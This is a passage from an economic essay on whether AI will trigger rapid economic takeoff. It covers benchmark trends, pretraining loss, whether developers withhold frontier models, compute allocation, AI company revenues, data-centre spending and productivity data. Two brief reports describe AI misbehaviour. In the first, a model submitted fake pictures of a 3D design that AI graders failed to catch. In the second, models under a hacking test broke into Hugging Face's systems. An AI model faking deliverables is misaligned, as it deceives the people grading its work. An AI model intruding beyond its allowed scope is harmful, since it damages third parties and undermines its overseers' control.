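The Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects described in the previous section, offers a rough check on Davidson's three years. The figures here come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The test contains 240 projects from 23 fields, worth more than $144,000 in total, and human professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 4.17%, then to about 16% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November 2026.

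In just over a year, the odds of success rose about 27-fold, from 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10. If they kept multiplying at that rate, the best score would go from 20% to 90% in about 13 months, close to the fast end of Davidson's range.

This extrapolation probably makes the window look too short. Part of the rise came from a better set-up, in which one copy of the model inspects another's work and sends it back for correction. The July leader could also spend up to $150 on each project, while its rivals had $50. American export controls interrupted its run after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others. The remaining projects may also be the hardest. And the index probably overstates how ready AI is for real clients, as the previous section explained.

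A different measure, pretraining loss, suggests that the pace itself has increased. A language model first learns by predicting text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses that record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

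One would expect this if AI is now improving the methods that produce better AI, but OpenAI may just have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI made the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that the sample of test data was small.

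Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Conversely, the indices of ability show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The sevenfold figure is therefore poor evidence that the window has become seven times shorter.

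### What would settle the length

OpenAI's next few models should help separate the explanations. If the steep fall in loss came from a backlog of old research, it should flatten once the company has used up that backlog. If AI is driving the fall, loss should keep dropping quickly even when spending on computing grows no faster than before. Companies could make this easier to judge by testing their models on the same text, though differences in how models split text into tokens would still complicate the comparison.

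Data on how fast algorithms improve when computing power stays fixed would be more informative, because that rate determines whether AI researchers can keep accelerating progress by themselves. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks AI companies to publish such data. They would have to measure the rate carefully, because some methods help little except in very large training runs. In his invented example, a method that improves efficiency 1.1 times in a small run improves it fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A company that couldn't get more chips would find few new methods of that kind, however many AI researchers it had.

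Researchers also need a date for the start of the window. To find it, they could test AI on ordinary jobs, weight each task by what people earn for it, and record when AI could do tasks worth a fifth of the total. People would have to grade the work. When the Remote Labor Index's developers tried AI graders, the graders overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, the model had submitted fake pictures of a 3D design, and a grader could tell they were fake only by opening the design itself.

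## Whether developers would sell their best systems

Customers can adopt AI before takeoff only if someone sells it to them. Christiano's third premise is that someone will, because selling it is profitable. Hanson's imaginary company UberTool instead kept its main improvements to itself. A developer that did the same could own a system worth trillions of dollars a year while economic growth stayed ordinary.

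Christiano's forecast doesn't require developers to sell their best systems, because selling slightly older models in huge quantities would still raise output. It becomes doubtful only if the best private systems get far ahead of anything customers can buy.

### What a developer gains by selling

Selling a model helps to pay for the next one. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, the February interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that a company that put all its computing into training and served nobody couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's computing, because it would have no revenue. In his hypothetical example, a model brings in $4 billion in a year and costs $1 billion to run, while the company spends $10 billion training its successor. The company then has to raise $7 billion from investors. If it kept the model to itself, it would have to raise $10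 billion with no customers to show them.

Anthropic could survive without customers for a while. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to the document it published in October before offering shares to the public. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra, so its cash would cover more than three years of spending at that rate. But it has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times its cash. To pay for that, it will need a great many customers or investors willing to wait a very long time for a return.

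Competition gives developers a reason to sell their best systems soon. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of ability. If a developer withheld a new model for a year, customers could probably get something as good elsewhere by then, for little more than the cost of running it.

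A developer could instead use the model to make money directly. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that customers get most of the value. He thought the trading firm Jane Street earned far more from the AI it bought than Anthropic earned by selling it, and that Meta did too, by improving its advertising. Anthropic could perhaps set up its own trading desk, but it doesn't have Meta's billions of users to show advertisements to, so it can get a share of Meta's gains only by selling to Meta.

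### Copying, misuse and state secrecy

A rival can buy access to a model, ask it thousands of questions and train its own model on the answers, which engineers call distillation. According to the blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and the copy gets measurably better at coding, hacking or biology. Fifty office workers who each used the model once a day would produce that many in 200 working days, so a developer can't identify copying from heavy use alone. A developer that didn't sell access to its model would prevent such copying. If rivals depend heavily on copying, their four-month lag would also grow, making it more attractive to withhold the model.

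Developers have so far responded to the risk of misuse by selling their models in a restricted form, because software can block dangerous requests while the model answers the rest. A developer that keeps a dangerous model private must still spend resources on safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's own models for harmful behaviour takes about 20% as much computing as those models use.

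Rivalry gives governments another reason for secrecy. Kokotajlo imagined a sort of cold war in which superpowers keep most of the world's best AI research off the market. In this scenario, world output doesn't speed up, though it could if governments released the technology.

Governments have kept useful technology secret before. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. The economy lost little, because American researchers published the same ideas within a few years, and the method now protects online payments. A government can keep a technology out of the economy only if it has a long lead or controls everyone who could catch up.

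In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it can control the country's companies. It ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On 12 June, three days after putting one of them, Fable 5, on general sale, Anthropic cut off all customers from both, presumably because it had no quick way to check their nationality.

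Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that officials had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. The government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic after about three weeks. The episode only partly supports Kokotajlo's scenario, because the government had wanted to keep the models from foreigners and had shown no interest in keeping them from American firms.

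A government that took the best AI off the market for years would also have to replace private investment. Dylan Patel put 2026 capital spending on AI computing at a little over $1 trillion, about what the United States spends on defence. Companies spend this money because they expect sales. Hoarding is more plausible in the last year or two before takeoff, when the data centres would already exist and a government might think winning justified any sacrifice.

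### Customers or research

Even a developer with no interest in secrecy has to choose between using its computing to serve customers and using it for research. It pays for the chips either way, so their cost doesn't affect the choice. It should sell an hour of computing only if what customers pay for it, minus the other costs of serving them, is more than it expects the hour to be worth in research.

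Suppose a developer has 1,000 megawatts of computing (the industry measures data centres by the power they draw) and earns a margin of $50 million a year on each megawatt it sells. Suppose also that research has diminishing returns, so that one more megawatt of it is worth $30 billion divided by the number already in use, or about $21 billion for each doubling of research computing. The 600th megawatt is then worth $50 million in research, the same as the margin from selling it. Each further megawatt is worth less in research than that margin, so the developer sells the other 400.

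| Margin on each megawatt sold | Worth of each doubling of research | Megawatts in research | Megawatts sold | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $21 billion | 600 | 400 | $20 billion |
| $100 million | $21 billion | 300 | 700 | $70 billion |
| $100 million | $62 billion | 900 | 100 | $10 billion |
| $50 million | $62 billion | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, customers value the model twice as much as in the first, but the developer earns half as much from them because research has become three times as valuable. Better AI can therefore shrink the market for AI. More computing expands that market, since with 3,000 megawatts and the values in the first row, the developer would still want only 600 for research and would sell the other 2,400.

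Amodei cited diminishing returns when the host asked why Anthropic wouldn't put 70% of its computing into research instead of about half. He said the extra $20 billion would buy only a slightly better model, and the company might do better to spend it on serving customers or hiring engineers. He also said customer demand largely determines the split, so research gets less computing if demand is higher than expected.

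The table leaves out the additional computing a developer can buy with its revenue. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a megawatt of computing usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. At that rate, selling the use of a megawatt this year can pay for about four next year. Even a developer that cares only about research should therefore sell, unless progress is so fast that using a megawatt for research now is worth more than using four next year.

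That calculation changes when computing is scarce. SpaceX has rented out computing at $25 million to $40 million a megawatt. At the higher price, $50 million buys only 1.25 megawatts. If developers bid up the price of computing far enough, selling will no longer increase the research they can do later. They might then sell only to the few customers who pay most, such as trading firms and drug companies, and AI would do little for the rest of the economy.

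### Whether the shift to research has begun

Dylan Patel estimated that leading developers use about 50% of their computing for research, 10% to train the models they release, and 40% to serve customers. He expects the customers' share to keep falling, though he acknowledges that most people in the industry expect it to rise. He thinks a company that could earn $60 million or $70 million a megawatt would rather build AGI than pay dividends.

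His evidence is indirect. Anthropic was adding more computing each month but was no longer adding $25 billion of annualised revenue a month, so he concluded a growing part of the new computing was going to research. Slower revenue growth could have other causes. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models did poorly for a while compared with its rivals', and that customers disliked the rules on how long Anthropic keeps their data when they use Fable. Some people also blame the summer. Dylan Patel himself said companies were earning less from each megawatt than they could because they were not releasing their best models.

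Anthropic's accounts don't settle the question. According to Sacra, the ratio of revenue to computing and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, as one would expect if the company had moved chips from customers to research. But Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. If that computing had cost a third less, the ratio would hardly have fallen, and SpaceX's prices suggest that Anthropic may have paid at least that much extra. The published costs also combine research with serving customers, so outsiders can't work out the split.

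### What developers have held back

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be many months before the company released anything that good at mathematics. The following spring Anthropic held back a more broadly useful model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, described it as the company's most capable model to date.

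Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that look after important software. The launch partners in its *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic later added about 150 others. Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that its own staff were meanwhile using the model heavily for coding and generating data.

Anthropic said it had limited the release of Mythos purely for safety, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that sceptics suspected a shortage of computing power. They had some evidence in a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally published. According to The Information, Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive" to serve in the draft and said it would have to make the model much more efficient before any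 general release. Both explanations may be true, and either would support Christiano's argument, because a company can improve its safeguards and its efficiency within months.

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale at twice the price of its Opus models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the updated version of Mythos Preview, with safeguards that block or redirect risky requests. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained, so the company apparently had nothing better in reserve when Fable 5 went on sale.

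The safeguards affect most customers little. On a test of scientific research, the latest Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos scores 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. The safeguards may matter more to people who work on AI. Dylan Patel complained that he couldn't use the restricted model to make AI software run faster. If a developer blocks mainly that sort of request, most of the economy gets nearly the full benefit of the model, while the developer keeps much of the model's value for AI research to itself. Christiano's forecast could then still come true, but the developer's private lead in research would be hard for outsiders to see.

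By August, Anthropic had a stronger model than the ones it sold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was using the model heavily for coding and data generation and had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to sell. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. By November customers could buy Fable 5.2, which scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 on the Remote Labor Index, so Model 2's lead may have lasted only a few months.

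OpenAI delayed its Astra model around the same time. During a test of hacking ability, some of its other models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. It announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that selected testers would get access to its strongest hacking abilities first.

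A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that all this had delayed the release by "a certain number of weeks". Two days later, a limited group of organisations got the model, and paying users and developers were due to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Dylan Patel said that OpenAI wasn't using Astra widely inside the company either, so the delay probably did little to widen the gap between private and public AI.

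Customers also had an alternative during OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted the pause with Anthropic's insistence that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. One developer's caution has little effect on the economy if another sells something nearly as good, though a government order could stop them all.

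### How large a gap would matter

If the value of the best AI quadruples every year, a developer whose products are two months behind its best model offers customers about four fifths of that model's value. Products six months behind offer half, and products two years behind offer a sixteenth. The delays in 2026 were mostly weeks or a few months, which fits Christiano's picture of developers earning a great deal from slightly weaker systems.

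A fixed delay between building a model and selling it matters more as progress speeds up. If the best model's value rose sixteenfold a year, products six months behind it would offer only a quarter of that value. Dylan Patel expects that if takeoff begins, Anthropic will keep its best model about six months ahead of what it sells, partly for safety and partly to stay ahead of competitors. Sales would then become a worse guide to the best systems during takeoff, when governments would most need to know about them.

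Investors will fund an AI developer that sells nothing, at least for a while. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion at a reported valuation of $32 billion without offering a product.

This weakens Christiano's argument less than it seems to. Dylan Patel estimated that the main training stage for Mythos took under 200 megawatts for about two months. At the prices he usually assumes, that would cost at most about $500 million, which Safe Superintelligence could easily afford. But the research leading up to such a run costs far more. By his figures, Anthropic expects to have more than 5,000 megawatts by the end of 2026, and half of that would cost $25 billion to $38 billion a year. A company without customers could compete only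 if it needed far fewer experiments, perhaps because it had found the kind of different method Byrnes expects.

### How much could stay secret

Developers cannot hide their spending, but they can hide what their chips are doing. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, and a company that wants to sell shares has to publish its accounts. But by Dylan Patel's figures, a training run the size of Mythos would use about 4% of Anthropic's power at the end of 2026, and nobody watching a data centre from outside could distinguish it from ordinary research. Staff talk and companies make mistakes, as the leaked draft about Mythos showed, but the public learned about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it.

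The most useful disclosure would be the date when a developer's staff began using each model widely and the date when customers could buy it. If the interval grew from two months to a year while models were improving quickly, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's premise. Developers could also report each quarter how much computing they use for customers and for research, which would test Dylan Patel's claim directly.

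The difference in ability is harder to report. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements. The company could enter the private model in the Remote Labor Index. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and they could check the results without publishing anything that would help others copy the model. These evaluators would have no access to a secret government project, for which the best evidence might be a very large data centre with no customers.

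## AI revenue, investment and measured growth from 2023 to 2026

AI developers have sold a great deal of AI, even if they keep some for their own use. Anthropic had almost no revenue at the start of 2023. Amodei has said that its revenue reached $100 million that year, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue was $17 billion.

The earlier figures are annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. For a company growing this fast, annualised revenue is much larger than the revenue it has received. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was on track to finish 2025 with annualised revenue of nearly $10 billion, but had taken in only about $2.6 billion in the first nine months of the year. At the time, Anthropic was telling investors that its annualised revenue could reach $70 billion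 by 2028. Its latest quarterly revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, so it has come close to that level about two years early.

OpenAI started earlier and has grown less steeply. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售* (吕, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gave a figure of about $50 billion for the end of September 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported roughly the same figure for the end of November, which suggests two months without growth, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

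### Why the two companies' figures differ

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell some of their AI through cloud providers, but they account for these sales differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider that keeps $20. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's $20 as a cost. On some of its partner sales, OpenAI records only the $80 it keeps. Either method is acceptable, and the company is left with $80 in both cases.

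A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's accounting method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. That would put Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue at $61 billion to $64 billion, still ahead of OpenAI's $50 billion. But investors had expected nearly $70 billion from OpenAI, and Axios later reported that this figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. By that method, the two companies have about the same revenue.

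On any of these measures, their AI sales are running at $110 billion to $140 billion a year, about 0.1% of world output.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell a lot of AI, but mostly inside cloud services, advertising and office software, so their accounts give no comparable figure. Microsoft told investors in January 2025 that its AI business had passed $13 billion a year. That included computing for AI developers, so adding it to OpenAI's revenue would double-count money that customers paid OpenAI and OpenAI then paid Microsoft. Federal Reserve staff find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the US software industry's output.

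### Slower growth in late 2026

Anthropic published its accounts in the autumn of 2026, before selling shares to the public.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | loss of about $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | profit of $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | loss of $567 million |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The dollar increase also fell, from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. Most of the third-quarter increase seems to have come early in the quarter. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimates that monthly revenue barely rose between July and September. 赵, in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, puts monthly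 growth at 3.4% to 6.6% in August and September, after about 33% a month since the end of 2025. If that slower pace lasted, revenue would still grow 50% to 115% in a year.

Some of the slowdown reflects lower prices. Anthropic reported that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, quarterly growth would have been about 52%. Spending by the biggest buyers may also have levelled off. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) uses payments data from more than 85,000 American businesses and finds that their AI spending peaked in July among the heaviest spenders. Wallstreetcn's article adds that the same businesses were still using more AI every month but switching to cheaper models. If so, use has recently grown faster than revenue.

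### Losses and what they mean

Most of Anthropic's reported losses in 2025 and the first half of 2026 were accounting charges that had little to do with selling AI. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports a loss of $42 billion for 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was a similar charge. The charges arose because Anthropic had borrowed money on notes that lenders can exchange for its shares. If the shares that a $1 billion note converts into become worth $4 billion, the company has to record a $3 billion loss, although it hasn't paid anyone. The charge grew because investors thought Anthropic was worth more.

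The operating loss excludes that charge, so it is more informative. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term computing and about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges and stock-based pay, it made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% the quarter before. OpenAI is further from covering its costs. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for each dollar it earned.

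A seller can lose money on a product that is very valuable to its customers, as in the example of the firm with the two invoice clerks. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies finding that households also gained a lot from earlier technologies such as online shopping and good internet access.

Losses matter if a company is selling below cost. If a service costs $40 to provide and the company charges $20, its revenue shows only that customers value the service at $20 or more, and many might leave if the price doubled. This is less of a worry for Anthropic, whose revenue covered the cost of all its operations, including research, in the second quarter. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether it sells below cost, because they don't separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research.

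Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger risk to the company than its losses so far. Its draft prospectus in September listed at least $518 billion of future spending on computing and infrastructure, and by November the total was about $895 billion. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, about $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and about $448 billion by the end of 2030. Some $214 billion of the total is less firm because it depends on conditions such as a partner raising money or finishing a building.

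The $70 billion committed for the first year is about equal to Anthropic's current annual revenue. The commitments then average about $116 billion a year through 2030. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. To meet the later commitments while spending the same share of revenue, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, roughly three times its current rate.

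### Spending on data centres

Companies have been building data centres because they expect growth like this. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle for 2020, 2025 and 2026. The companies' own accounts give rough totals for 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Capital spending by the five companies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion |
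| 2023 | roughly $155 billion |
| 2024 | roughly $240 billion |
| 2025 | more than $400 billion |
| 2026 | more than $800 billion (projected) |

These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounts for most of the recent rise. In 2026, for the first time, the five companies are set to spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations bring in. They increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders to pay for the rest.

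Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $41 billion. Based on developers' planned projects, he forecasts $10.3 trillion of American investment between 2025 and 2032. That would average about 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than for the railways, electrification or the telecoms boom of the 1990s. The total is close to the $10 trillion that Christiano guessed in 2021 for all spending on the way to transformative AI.

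If 2025 and 2026 account for about $1.5 trillion of that total, spending from 2027 to 2032 would have to average nearly $1.5 trillion a year. Spending in 2027 will probably be lower than that. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts current American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. In one of its scenarios, annual spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year and reaches about $1.1 trillion by the end of 2027.

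Part of the increase in spending comes from higher prices for the same equipment. Carollo and colleagues report that prices of memory chips and other goods that data centres need have risen sharply enough to push up overall inflation.

### Growth from building AI

AI can raise output both when companies build data centres and chips for it and when people use it. A hospital using AI might treat more patients, or a software firm finish more projects, with the same staff. Christiano's argument predicts growth from using AI. Growth from building it can show up in the statistics years earlier, because companies build in anticipation of customers.

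Growth from building also stops sooner. Suppose a country spends 1% of its GDP on data centres one year and 2% in each of the next two, and makes everything itself. The spending adds about one percentage point to growth in the second year. It adds nothing in the third, although just as much is being built, because spending has stopped rising. If spending then falls back to 1%, it takes about a point off growth.

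The effect on GDP is smaller for the United States because most of the equipment is imported. If a company buys $100 of servers and $90 goes to foreign manufacturers, investment rises by $100, imports by $90, and GDP by only $10. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) traced AI through the US national accounts for the first three quarters of 2025 and found a very large boost to demand but a smaller contribution to GDP growth.

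Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate the whole effect of building data centres. He took the spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumed that 75% of it went to foreign suppliers. In the model, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates when demand grows too fast, which discourages other investment. He found that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points.

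The stock market added about as much again, because hopes for AI raised share prices and people who own shares spend more when they feel richer. Including this effect raises Furman's estimate to about 0.6% of GDP. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites Bigot and Espic's estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents more a year for each extra dollar of shares they own. A $3 trillion fall in share prices would therefore cut their spending by about $80 billion a year, or roughly 0.25% of GDP.

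Together, the two estimates suggest that the boom is large for the companies involved but modest for the economy. Furman estimates that if it ended and share prices lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. He doesn't consider the model definitive, and a disorderly fall in markets could do more damage than it accounts for.

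These figures are much lower than one that circulated widely a year earlier. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, reported Furman's calculation that American growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% a year without data centres and information technology. The calculation removed one type of investment from the total, but didn't remove the imports that went with it or allow for how the money, workers and electricity would otherwise have been used. Furman had warned that other industries would probably have grown more without the boom. His newer work gives this some support, since private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

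Christiano's test uses world output, which includes chips made in Taiwan or South Korea, so the imports have to be added back. American spending above trend is about $440 billion a year. If it displaced nothing else, it would have raised world output by at most about 0.4% since mid-2024, or around 0.2 percentage points a year. The International Monetary Fund has seen no acceleration in world growth over that period, and it expects slower growth in 2026 than in 2025.

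The construction depends on expectations about customers that companies don't yet have. Investors still share those expectations, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But expectations can change quickly. By early November some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier hopes of $2 trillion.

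### Growth from using AI

If firms were producing much more with AI, that should show up in output per hour of work. American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is about 0.9% in three months, and quarterly figures vary a lot. In manufacturing the annual rate was only 0.3%. Over the full year to the third quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a rise of 2.1%, so growth in the previous three quarters averaged about 1.6% a year.

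Furman said in July that output per hour had also risen by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. The latest year therefore looks like the six before it, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. Carollo and colleagues similarly find that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity appears small so far, and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread.

Output per hour can rise without better technology. If a bakery gives each baker a second oven, each one bakes more bread per hour using the same technology as before. Economists therefore also calculate growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Some versions also remove the effect of working existing machines and staff harder when business is good.

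The gain nearly vanishes by this stricter measure. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco series. Total factor productivity adjusted in this way grew just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5%. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports other Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai in July that he found no AI effect in the 2024 and 2025 figures, and that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026.

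Others see the beginnings of a gain. The economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the benefits of AI found in individual studies weren't yet visible in national statistics, but he changed his mind in March 2026, after the government revised its figures sharply upwards. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that output per hour in the information sector, which includes software, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. One would expect to see an effect there first. But if the sector makes up a twentieth of the economy, a rise of five percentage points in its productivity growth adds only a quarter of a point to national productivity growth.

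The strict measure may also miss real gains. A firm looks unproductive while it reorganises around AI, as the productivity J-curve predicts. Furman thinks this is happening to some firms, which have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have produced little extra output. He thinks most firms hardly use AI, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot.

If the successful firms and the experimenting firms each produce a tenth of output, for example, and the first group becomes 10% more productive while the second becomes 5% less productive, the whole economy gains only 0.5%. Furman estimated that AI had probably contributed roughly half a percentage point in total since 2019, and in November he still described the signs as "debatable and not large".

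Firms' reports are consistent with this. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives thought AI had made their firms more productive and expected larger gains, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The benefits seemed to come mainly from new products and extra demand, and less from cutting costs. This is encouraging for growth because extra sales add to output at once, while savings on staff may take years to do so.

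Economists disagree more about the future. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026), a Richmond Fed article, contrasts two of them. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, wrote in 2024 that the tasks AI was then expected to do could hardly produce very large gains for the economy. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, sees the potential for "massive productivity gains". Acemoglu's assessment predates AI agents that can finish a day's programming alone, so it is weak evidence about current models. Brynjolfsson's claim is about potential, so current statistics can't refute it.

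### Distance from 9% and 19%

The eight-year and four-year doublings of world output that Christiano predicted require growth of about 9% and 19% a year. Growth in output per hour isn't quite the same as growth in total output, because hours worked also change, but it gives a sense of scale.

| Annual growth | Where the figure comes from | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | American output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 33 |
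| 2.5% | Furman's forecast for American output per hour | 28 |
| 3.1% | World output in 2026, as the IMF expects | 23 |
| 10% | Hopes in Silicon Valley, according to Furman | 7 |
| 18.9% | Christiano's four-year doubling | 4 |

Furman is fairly optimistic about AI. He thinks firms are using only a small part of what existing models can do, and he expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%. Even so, he rejects the idea of 10% growth. If he is right, output will not come close to doubling in eight years.

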